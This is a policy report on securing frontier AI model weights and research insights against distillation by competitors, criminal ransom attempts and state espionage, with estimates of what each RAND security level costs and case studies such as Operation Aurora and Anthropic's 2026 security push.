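A competitor can cheaply buy the answers it needs to copy a model. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost $480,000 in total if they averaged 2,000 tokens each, at a price of $15 per million tokens. The copier still has to choose good questions, throw out bad answers and train its own model, but it avoids much of the research that went into the original. It can then undercut the original developer or give its model away.

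In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

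| Company | Period the agencies give | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Copied from Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models, especially at software engineering and customer service |
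| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Copied reasoning and software skills from Claude and Gemini models for its M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Copied from Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's coding and its work as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and also copied from Claude Opus |

The copiers spread their requests over many routes. They used cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is, and gray-market proxies, known as transfer stations, that get around regional bans. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route closed, software moved the traffic to another.

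The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. Their evidence is mostly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which doesn't show how much the copies gained. They also say that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of targets includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so several of the listed models can't have helped train the original version. These problems leave the campaigns' effect uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on the campaigns themselves, some of which Anthropic had described independently.

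Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of its seven categories of misuse, and the only case involving Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, was a distillation case. That fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot copied from Fable 5, since a copier wants the best model available, while criminals and spies can make do with a weaker one.

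Developers have tried to make distillation harder. In September 2024 OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. A copier can learn more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Anthropic trained software to recognize distillation traffic. A copier may send thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts that share payment details and are active at the same times, whereas an ordinary customer's prompts vary in topic and timing.

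Such detectors sometimes flag paying customers by mistake. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. If the developer bans them all, it may lose more revenue than the copiers would have cost it. The agencies recommend a gentler response: subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers make worse training data. An honest customer wrongly flagged would then get worse answers without knowing why.

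Neither the agencies nor any developer has published a measurement of how much these defenses weaken the copies. In a laboratory test in 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues changed how a model chose its words, which made its reasoning much less useful for training another model. Stronger distortion also made the original model less accurate, so a developer would have to trade accuracy for protection. The signs outside the laboratory are not very encouraging. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies report that copiers now check the quality of answers to detect tampering. The agencies were still finding new campaigns in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had put most of these defenses in place.

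The courts offer less protection against distillation than against the theft of files. The federal definition of "improper means" excludes reverse engineering, so a copier can argue that it only studied a product it had paid for. A developer can reply that the copier lied to open accounts and broke the terms of use. *USA* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, described the legal status of distillation as less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft. Even a clear court victory would be hard to enforce against a company whose money and staff are in China.

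### OpenAI closes some doors inside

OpenAI's worries about distillation also led it to restrict its own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had overhauled its security to guard against corporate espionage. It had cut the number of people who could see its new algorithms, a policy that employees called "tenting." Staff developing o1, for example, had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing the model in shared areas. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and required explicit approval before systems that held model weights could connect to the internet.

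A secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. As a rough calculation, if 1,000 people know a secret and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent. With 100 people, it falls to less than 10 percent. But restricting access also slows research, because researchers outside a project can't spot its mistakes or reuse its good ideas. People at OpenAI told the newspaper that the policy had at first made their work difficult, because they had access to either everything or nothing.

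People close to OpenAI said the company began changing its security in 2024 and sped up the changes after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation. OpenAI said it was investing aggressively in security because it wanted to lead the industry, not in response to any particular incident.

These accounts can both be partly true. Tenting and fingerprint scanners don't stop a customer from collecting a model's answers, so distillation alone can't explain these measures. DeepSeek's success may have shown OpenAI how close its competitors were and made protecting every secret seem more urgent. OpenAI could also have been worried about spies, since US authorities had warned technology companies about them in 2024.

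### Does lost revenue loosen the purse strings?

The timing of AI companies' security measures, which no law required, suggests that the companies protect their models when they can see money at risk. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI introduced ID checks in April, and by July OpenAI had tightened internal access. By early 2026, Anthropic was running detectors and publishing their results.

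Developers haven't published what they spend on these defenses, but the ones against distillation look fairly cheap. A team of engineers can build a detector in a few months and run it on records the company already keeps. Rebuilding a data center or isolating every copy of the weights is slower and costs much more. Companies that respond quickly to distillation therefore might not respond as quickly to a threat that is more expensive to stop.

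Distillation is also unusually easy for the developer to notice. The copier sends its questions to the developer's own servers and later releases a product on the open market. Managers can count the suspicious accounts, read the competitor's test scores and track how many customers leave. An executive asking for money to prevent the undetected theft of weights would have much less evidence to justify the spending.

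Even here, the profit motive doesn't fully protect models. If Anthropic blocks a copier, the copier can turn to OpenAI or Google, whose models are also good to train a copy on. Anthropic might then lose customers to a copy of someone else's model. Each developer gains more if all of them block the copier, but each has to pay for its own detectors and deal with its own angry customers. It may also hesitate to tell competitors about the accounts it has caught. In September 2026, nearly two years after the campaigns they describe began, the agencies asked companies to share this information. They also recommended a fairly basic check, which is to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows.

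Commercial harm seems to lead model owners to spend more on security, at least when they can see the harm and the remedy is cheap. The best evidence comes from threats that meet both conditions, so it is a poor guide to how companies will respond to other threats.

### What a break-in is worth to a criminal

A criminal gang wants money and has many possible victims. If an attempt costs the gang c and has a probability p of bringing in V, the gang profits on average only when p × V is greater than c. The victim's loss affects that calculation only to the extent that the gang can turn it into a ransom or a sale.

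Suppose a break-in costs a gang $50,000 in time and tools, and the ransom would be $500,000. The gang needs a better than 10 percent chance of success to profit on average. If a company brings the chance down to 5 percent, attacking it would lose money on average, even though a determined attacker could still get in after enough tries. The gang will probably choose an easier target, such as a company that left a password in its code.

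ShinyHunters, a loose collective of thieves, seems to choose many of its victims opportunistically. Anthropic found suspected members using Claude to break into companies, steal their data and threaten to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys that programmers had left in the code. Working keys led to most of that thief's known break-ins. Another suspected member broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. These thieves weren't looking for a particular secret, so a company could avoid much of the danger by removing keys from its code, installing security updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

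Criminals who want to use a frontier model can steal a customer's access key, which is easier than stealing the model. Some have done this, including one who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Someone else paid the bill, and the thief didn't need chips to run the model.

AI has made criminals' attempts cheaper. Anthropic wrote that lone operators were now running campaigns against many victims that a year earlier would have required several skilled people. In one case, a thief went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If AI cuts the cost of the $50,000 break-in to $5,000, the gang can expect to profit whenever its chance of success is better than 1 percent. A company that was safe when the gang had a 5 percent chance would have to reduce that chance to 1 percent to deter it again. A gang with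 few skilled people also used to have to choose among its targets, but with software that can attack hundreds of companies at once, it has less reason to pass over the better-protected ones.

A frontier developer is also a more lucrative target than most companies. If a gang thought it could get a $20 million ransom for a set of weights, it could spend $1 million on the attempt, the upper limit of RAND's budget for an OC3 operation, and still profit on average if its chance of being paid were above 5 percent. Protection that would deter the gang from attacking an ordinary software company might therefore not be enough. However, the developer has a good reason to refuse to pay, because it can't check that the gang has deleted every copy of the weights, whereas a company that pays to unlock its own files can check that they open.

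Stolen weights are hard to resell because few companies could use them without risking a lawsuit. But a market for stolen secrets does exist. In February 2026 the US government sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian broker, and two of his companies in connection with secrets stolen from a US company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes this as the first use of a 2022 law against trade-secret theft.

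How much a gang could earn by stealing a frontier model's weights depends on the buyer. Banerjee guessed that some states would pay $100 million. At that price, a gang could spend $1 million on an attempt with a 2 percent chance of success and still expect to double its money.

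## Why an intelligence service is a different opponent

A gang gives up on a target when the chance of success times the value of the prize, p × V, falls below the cost of trying, c. An intelligence service can reason the same way, but both kinds of attacker also have to think about getting caught. If q is the chance of that and F is the harm that would follow, an attack makes sense when

p × V > c + q × F

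F may be years in prison for a criminal, but for a state it is usually a diplomatic protest and the loss of some hacking tools. V is also often much larger for a state.

Suppose a developer's defenses leave any attacker with a 1 percent chance of copying its weights. A gang that spent $1 million hoping for a $20 million ransom would get back $200,000 on average, so it would stay away. A government that valued the same weights at $5 billion for its armed forces and spent $10 million on the attempt would get back $50 million on average. Even if it expected exposure to bring $100 million in sanctions, a 10 percent chance of exposure would add only $10 million to its expected cost, so the defense that deterred the gang would not deter the government.

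### Prizes without a market price

States steal many things that have no market price. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and now runs the AI nonprofit Palisade Research, gave the F-35 fighter as an example in a February 2024 talk. Chinese hackers stole many of the plane's plans by breaking into some of the less secure companies that worked on it. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone. If the plans saved China even 2 percent of that, they were worth $1 billion, which is RAND's upper limit for the budget of a single OC5 operation.

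Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which people applying for security clearances list their debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its own officers' records elsewhere. According to Ladish, this exposed officers posing as diplomats, because their names were missing from the stolen files, and the agency had to bring many of them home. No company would have paid much to learn who those officers were.

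A stolen AI model could stay valuable to a state for longer than it does to its owner. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a theft might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worried most about a model that could help someone do something terrible. Such a model stays just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one, though by then the theft may no longer be costing the developer money.

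### Money and patience

A budget of $1 billion goes further for a state than for a newcomer, because the state has already paid for much of what it needs. RAND warned against judging a system's security by what an attacker would have to spend from scratch, such as $500,000 for an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that already has the flaw can use it many times. If each use has a 2 percent chance of exposing the flaw and forcing the state to replace it, the expected cost per use is $10,000.

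RAND gave some indications of how much states invest in hacking. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. North Korea, a poor country, allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on hacking, or about $400 million to $800 million.

An intelligence service can also keep the same target for years, whereas a gang that has paid its members for six months without a ransom will probably try someone else. A service with a 5 percent chance of getting in each month has an 84 percent chance of getting in at least once in three years.

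In 2019, hackers began a patient operation by tampering with the software updates of SolarWinds, an American company. Investigators linked the hackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 organizations installed the updates, and the hackers chose to exploit more than 200, including Microsoft, the US Treasury and the Pentagon. Their software stayed inactive in each network for about two weeks before contacting them. A person then directed every intrusion by hand. According to Nevo, the hackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

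### Means that most criminals lack

The SolarWinds hackers reached their targets through a supplier, a method at which states excel. A developer buys chips, software, cloud services and air conditioning from other companies, and an attacker who corrupts any of these products may get past the developer's defenses. Criminals also do this with software, but tampering with hardware is much harder for them because it takes access to factories or shipments, or a long relationship with a manufacturer.

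States also collect software flaws that nobody has reported to the maker, known as zero-days. Good criminal hackers find some, but a state can employ dozens of researchers to look for them and can use its laws to get more. Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, and punish them severely for telling almost anyone else. Nevo said the government passes the flaws to its hacking units.

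An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail the developer's employees, appeal to their beliefs, or get one of its own people hired. It can threaten employees' relatives who live in its territory, and offer anyone who steals for it a safe home afterward. Nevo doubted that the head of any AI company could name 50 employees who were each at least 98 percent likely not to steal the weights. Even in such a group, if each member had a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights and decided independently, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of them would.

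Some spies can enter buildings, plant devices and pick up the faint signals that computers give off. At home, a government can order telephone and internet companies to hand over traffic, and it can promise its hackers that they will never face trial for what they do abroad. RAND mostly assumed that the attacking state was foreign. It thought developers would be much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services were willing to use the state's power against local companies.

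### How much more can a state do?

RAND tried to measure the difference by asking its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed at 38 types of attack. The experts scored each likelihood from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights.

Eight of the 38 attack types got the lowest score for every class up to OC3, which includes organized criminals and insiders, and a higher score for OC4 or OC5. A company that expects only criminals and competitors has no reason to defend against those eight. RAND also found that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak defenses against another. A developer could be very well protected against everyone who threatens its revenue and still be vulnerable to an intelligence service using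 any of those eight types.

The scores are rough averages. The experts disagreed most about how easily attackers could get unknown flaws in bulk and whether they could learn secrets from a computer's electricity use, heat or noise. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo rejected both views, because states have beaten standard industry security many times but have also failed to get some secrets they wanted.

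RAND suspected its estimates were too low, because experts can score only the attacks they know about. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The difference between states and other attackers looks smaller for algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who considered human sources the greatest threat. They rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, because these attacks often succeed through mistakes by the developer's staff.

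A developer that teaches its staff discretion to protect itself from competitors also gets some protection from spies, but it would still have trouble with a spy on its payroll. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that strict barriers between projects could limit what a planted employee learned, but that finding the employee would remain difficult.

### Taking a government to court

The threat of a lawsuit does much to restrain competitors but has almost no effect on a foreign government. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts. Victims of hacking have had little success with its exceptions, including those for commercial activity and for some injuries inside the United States. In 2019, a federal judge dismissed the Democratic National Committee's suit against Russia over the theft of its emails. The next year, the federal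 appeals court that covers California ruled that Qatar was immune from a suit by Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser who had accused it of hacking him.

Prosecutors can charge individual spies but can rarely bring them to trial. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and none of them has stood trial. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine secrets, was an exception because he traveled to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but in 2024 the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange.

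A developer also can't sue, complain or improve its defenses if it doesn't know about the theft. RAND wrote that most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Ladish noted that most of the targets listed in leaked records of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, have never appeared in public reports of break-ins. Both q and F are therefore small for a state.

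### When raising the cost isn't enough

A state that wants one particular model can't switch to an easier target, as a criminal gang can. Suppose again that the model is worth $5 billion to the state, but that an attempt to steal it has a 10 percent chance of success. If the developer raises the cost of an attempt from $10 million to $100 million, the state's expected gain is still about $400 million. Raising the cost further would deter the state only once an attempt cost nearly $500 million. The developer would do better to reduce the chance of success, but a state has the money and time to keep trying, so the defenses would have to withstand repeated, well-prepared attempts.

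States do pass over targets they want less when breaking in takes more resources. Ladish thought that the leading states could break into almost anything, but that limited resources forced them to choose. A company that was number 400 on China's list might be safe at SL4, because China would use its best people and tools elsewhere. He expected the top AI companies to be much higher on the list. He thought companies' incentives might get them to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

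A state might also not care whose model it steals. If three developers have models of similar quality, it can attack the one with the weakest security. Each developer then has a selfish reason to be more secure than the other two, which supports the idea that self-interest improves security. But once a developer is more secure than its competitors, it no longer has this reason to improve, even if the state could still break into all three. The public gains little if the state steals a similar model from another developer instead.

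### Operation Aurora

Google responded to a state attack by disclosing it publicly. In mid-December 2009 it discovered intruders in its network, in an operation later known as Aurora. The following month, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed a main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers reached only two accounts, and saw details such as subject lines but not the messages.

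The intruders had apparently also reached something more valuable to Google, the software that let people sign in to nearly all of its services with one password. The Independent's *Google cyberattack 'hit password system'* (2010) relayed a New York Times report that the theft involved this software, called Gaia. The intruders didn't seem to have taken users' passwords, but experts thought they might find weaknesses in the software that Google had missed.

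Three years later, current and former US officials said that the hackers had also got into a database of court orders for surveillance, according to The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013). China could have used the orders to learn which of its agents in the United States were under investigation, though officials didn't know how much the hackers had learned. To Chinese intelligence, the database may have been the most valuable thing Google had, but it earned Google nothing, so a security budget based on revenue would have given it little protection.

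The attack took preparation, since it used a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser that someone had probably discovered more than a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2010). George Kurtz, then technology chief at the security company McAfee, called the attack a watershed because governments had normally aimed such sophisticated operations at other governments and their contractors. He also thought it unusual that Google had risked disclosing the attack.

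Google asked the NSA for technical help in learning about the attackers, according to GigaLaw's *Google Seeks Assistance from National Security Agency* (2010). It also announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China, and in March 2010 it closed its search service there and sent users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google lost business as a result, although anger about censorship and surveillance motivated the decision as much as security did.

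Then Google rebuilt its internal network. Kent Walker (2022), its president of global affairs, admitted that the company had been doing security wrong. The network had strong outer defenses, but anyone who got past them could reach a great deal. Google's new system, BeyondCorp, based access on who people were and what data they wanted, instead of giving broad access to anyone inside the network. According to *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019), Google published the first paper on the system about five years after the attack. Google also set up Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software, and began warning users when governments targeted them.

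*Innovating to Meet the Challenges of Today–and the Threats of Tomorrow* (Walker, 2022) called the rebuilding expensive and time-consuming but gave no figure. In 2022 Google was investing $10 billion over five years in cybersecurity, but that money covered much more than its response to Aurora.

Aurora is fairly good evidence that the profit motive can lead a company to improve its security. Google paid for years of improvements after a state attacked it. It had strong commercial reasons to do so, because people who don't trust it with their email can switch to another provider. It even paid for work that made its competitors' software safer.

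The case also shows how late a company can act. Google started rebuilding after the theft, and Walker said that some of the other victims either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them. BeyondCorp was also easier to justify than many other defenses, because it let employees work from anywhere without special connections to the office. Cutting researchers off from the internet has no such benefit. The new system didn't stop Linwei Ding, who had permission to open the files he copied.

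### Spies who steal for companies, and thieves who work for spies

Some intelligence services steal for companies in their own countries, so the line between states and commercial thieves isn't always clear. Nevo described Russian and Chinese groups that go after commercial secrets in large numbers and don't much mind being caught. These thefts threaten a developer's revenue, so it has a stronger reason to spend on security against them, and it may be able to sue the company that receives the secrets if that company sells products abroad. But the attacker still has a state's money and methods. A government can also let its companies copy models through distillation instead of breaking in to steal them.

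Other governments hire people to do their hacking. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, alleging that it had broken into email accounts for China's police and intelligence services. They said the company charged $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox and sometimes picked victims itself, then looked for a government buyer. An earlier group, Hidden Lynx, may also have worked for hire. The security company Symantec linked it to three attacks within two years that used previously unknown flaws, but found no conclusive ties to the Chinese government, according to techyes' *Hidden Lynx China hacker group targeted Google and defense contractors claims Symantec*.

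Like any gang, a contractor wants money, but its fee depends on what the theft is worth to the client. It may also have little fear of arrest while in its client's country.

Governments that can't develop their own hacking tools can buy them. Ladish described software from NSO Group, an Israeli company, that could take over an iPhone by sending it a message, even if the owner never opened it. An intelligence service with such software can do things that once required much larger teams.

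Some thieves succeed without any of this. Lapsus$, a loose group that Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft. It also stole information on graphics cards and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia, which its members got into by tricking people, without needing unknown flaws. Their success suggests that even large technology companies had not always bought enough protection against ordinary criminals, though they had strong commercial reasons to prevent such thefts.

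AI narrows part of the gap between criminals and states by doing some of the work for lone operators that a state would hire people to do. States use the same tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. If AI also makes unknown flaws easy to find, developers may need the same defenses against gangs that they once needed only against states, which would give them a commercial reason to pay for those defenses. But AI can't give a gang the power to order a phone company to hand over messages or to protect its members from extradition.

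## What each higher level of protection costs

Security costs a developer money and also slows its work, and the slowdown can be the larger loss. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and adds a control that costs $20 million a year to run. If the control also makes research 2 percent less productive, the company loses another $200 million worth of work each year.

Few cost estimates have been published. RAND wrote in 2024 that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next, but gave no dollar figures. The best way to judge the expense is to look at what a company would have to buy, whom it would have to hire and what its researchers would have to stop doing.

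### From good habits to real inconvenience

SL2 is mostly standard good practice, applied everywhere. The developer keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, encrypts them whenever they move, and logs every sensitive use of them. Staff log in with hardware security keys. Outside experts test the defenses, and a qualified person is always available to respond to a break-in. Keeping one post filled day and night takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. If each person costs $400,000 a year, the post costs at least $2 million a year.

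For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add encrypted disks, software to manage employees' phones, exit procedures, and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. They thought many of these measures, which most researchers would hardly notice, cost little compared with the security they bring.

SL3, unlike SL2, is meant to stop insiders, so it affects how employees work. Fewer of them may use the weights, and those who do must go through software that lets them run the model but not copy the weights. Some requests need a second person's approval. The company watches for unusual behavior by its staff and searches its buildings for hidden devices. It also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners, and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, giving the team access to the designs and code.

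At the third level for insights, researchers can't use their own devices or plug in external drives. They have to label documents by sensitivity, and software limits what they can copy, paste or capture from a screen. Such limits might have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied text from Google's files into a notes app, but they also hinder everyone who pastes text for a good reason. If the rules take up 15 minutes of each researcher's eight-hour day, the company loses about 3 percent of their working time.

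Closer monitoring can also interrupt the computers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that deciding how to contain a break-in is harder when stopping the machines wastes computing time. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a false alarm that stops a cluster of 100,000 chips for a day wastes $4.8 million. The paper also says that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks probably can't keep up with the volume of data in an AI data center.

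### The break after the third level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought a company could probably reach the third level of protection for insights while keeping a recognizable corporate structure, since some defense contractors and regulated businesses already work this way. They called the fourth and fifth levels "a fundamentally different mode of operation." The table shows how their levels would change a researcher's working life.

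| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a method | With teams that need it | Within formal compartments, with code words and separate confidentiality agreements | Within compartments that encryption keeps apart; some insights need two people to open | Nobody works in more than one top compartment |
| Equipment | Encrypted disks and managed phones | No personal devices or external drives | No outside devices or wireless internet in secure areas; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | A network with no connection to the outside world |
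| Working elsewhere | Over secure channels | With company devices | Only from approved fixed locations | Not allowed |
| Demands on the person | Security training | Screening of new hires, monitoring and spot checks | Reports on relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications and social media | Government-standard vetting, travel restrictions and possibly housing on site |

Level 4 also involves soundproofed rooms, shielding against radio signals, frequent replacement of hardware and searches of people leaving secure areas. Its rule against outside coding assistants would cost an AI developer less than it would cost most companies, because the developer can run its own model inside the secure network.

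For weights, the big change at SL4 is that the company must enforce the most important rules with specialized hardware instead of software or general-purpose hardware. This may mean setting up data centers differently. RAND called for four independent layers of security at SL4, up from two at SL3, so that an attacker with several unknown flaws would still face another layer. It called for eight at SL5. The company must also vet its investors and let the security team refuse other managers' requests.

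Among the measures for the higher levels, the experts who advised RAND disagreed most about those that would hurt productivity. Some said a company couldn't secure its weights unless at most a few dozen people had access to them. Others considered such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND thought better software for using the weights would ease this conflict.

### The price of a narrow connection

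Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave any system that holds the weights. SL4 includes hardware that enforces such a limit. Some experts thought it would be very effective and barely affect normal work. Others thought it would severely harm normal work and wouldn't stop theft.

A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right about different companies. Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI agents working on its research, and each writes 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Together they need a connection that carries 200 kilobytes a second. A thief using the entire connection would need about 162 days to copy a 2.8-terabyte model, and somebody would probably notice because the theft would block the agents' output.

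If the developer runs 100,000 agents, it needs 20 megabytes a second, which would let the thief finish in 39 hours. The developer could send out just the agents' results and keep their reasoning inside. If the results were a tenth of the text, the limit could be ten times lower and the thief would need about 16 days. A company that uses its models heavily therefore has to give up more convenience for the same protection.

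### Inside an SL5 laboratory

Under SL5, the company would do most of the work with its best models on systems cut off from the internet. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how a developer could operate that way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the group's first draft and covers the measures that take longest to prepare.

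In the draft, researchers work on a private network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves," smaller groups of machines that can access the most sensitive weights. Researchers can try new code fairly freely on the wider network, but code needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave. This would be hardest on people who study a model's internal workings, because they need the weights and can't write code interactively inside an enclave. If approval took a day, someone who now tries 20 small changes in an afternoon would have to prepare them all in advance and wait.

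The buildings are expensive too. The secure areas have no windows unless safety rules require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and someone with the highest clearance must escort every visitor, including repair technicians. The racks that hold the models need shielding that reduces the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

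Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any transfer too big for its limited connection goes by encrypted drive. A company therefore couldn't easily train one model across several data centers, because they normally exchange updates throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange of drives, but they call the idea speculative.

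The network also has no public access point, so a company couldn't use it to sell access to a model over the internet. The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model might be worth more for internal research than for sale. A developer that still wanted to sell that model would need a second copy outside the network, and a thief could try to steal that copy instead. In 2024 RAND likewise exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and called for more research on how to protect them at SL5.

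### What a company can't simply buy

Companies can't buy some of these protections. A private employer can question an applicant, check public records and interview references, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, but they're unsure whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

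A company that hired only people with government clearances might lose some of its best researchers. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, said in a May 2025 talk that the US clearance process is too slow for the AI industry (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). She also said that many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens and that developers can't replace them.

The draft standard also calls for AI chips that keep a model's data safe even if the computer around them is compromised or someone tampers with the chip itself. The protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't design against physical attacks. Developers would have to negotiate with chipmakers years in advance, because a chipmaker can't add these features to a finished design.

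The government also has encryption devices certified to a higher standard than a private company can normally buy. According to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, its hackers can also test defenses with methods that commercial testers can't copy. So even a developer willing to pay any price might need the state's help to reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that some measures at the fourth level of protection for insights might also need the state's help.

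### Why ideas cost more to guard than files

Most people who use a model's weights don't need to see them. A researcher can send the model a question or train it further while the weights stay on a locked server. Good software can therefore prevent users from copying the weights while still letting them do most of what they need.

Insights differ from weights because a researcher has to know an insight to use it. The only way to keep a training method from someone is to stop them from working with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore made compartments the central defense for insights, and they expected that protecting insights at high levels would slow work more than protecting weights would.

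Dividing researchers into even a few compartments prevents many conversations. A group of 1,000 researchers contains 499,500 pairs who could compare notes. If the company divides them into ten compartments of 100, only 49,500 of those pairs remain, a loss of about 90 percent. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but managers can't tell beforehand which ones would have mattered. One team may work for a month and use a lot of computing power on an approach that another team already knows doesn't work.

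The fifth level is especially awkward because it bars anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone who knows both how the company designs its models and how it prepares its data may see an improvement that a specialist in either would miss, but a spy would also most want to recruit that employee.

Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much this would slow a frontier developer. In Tadepalli's model of research progress, if compartments reduced researchers' output by 20 percent and computing power stayed the same, progress would slow by about 12 percent, putting the company about six weeks behind after a year. The 20 percent is only an assumption. The delay would be longer if the compartments also led teams to waste computing power on repeated experiments.

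Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. Her opinion carries some weight because she wants developers to reach SL5 and so has little reason to exaggerate how much it would hurt them. The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but they generally agreed that strong security was costly and that it was necessary to stop the strongest attackers.

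### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest public example of what a developer has given up for security. In early April 2026, the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that older access controls no longer worked well.

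Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The engineers reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. They blocked outgoing traffic from the computing clusters unless someone had allowed it, and required internal services to authenticate to one another. They also retired old systems and improved monitoring. None of this required shielded buildings or government clearances.

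Anthropic did not say how much the work cost. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and the work lasted three months, the company spent about $38 million on their time. Some of that paid for reliability and privacy work, and the estimate excludes the researchers' time.

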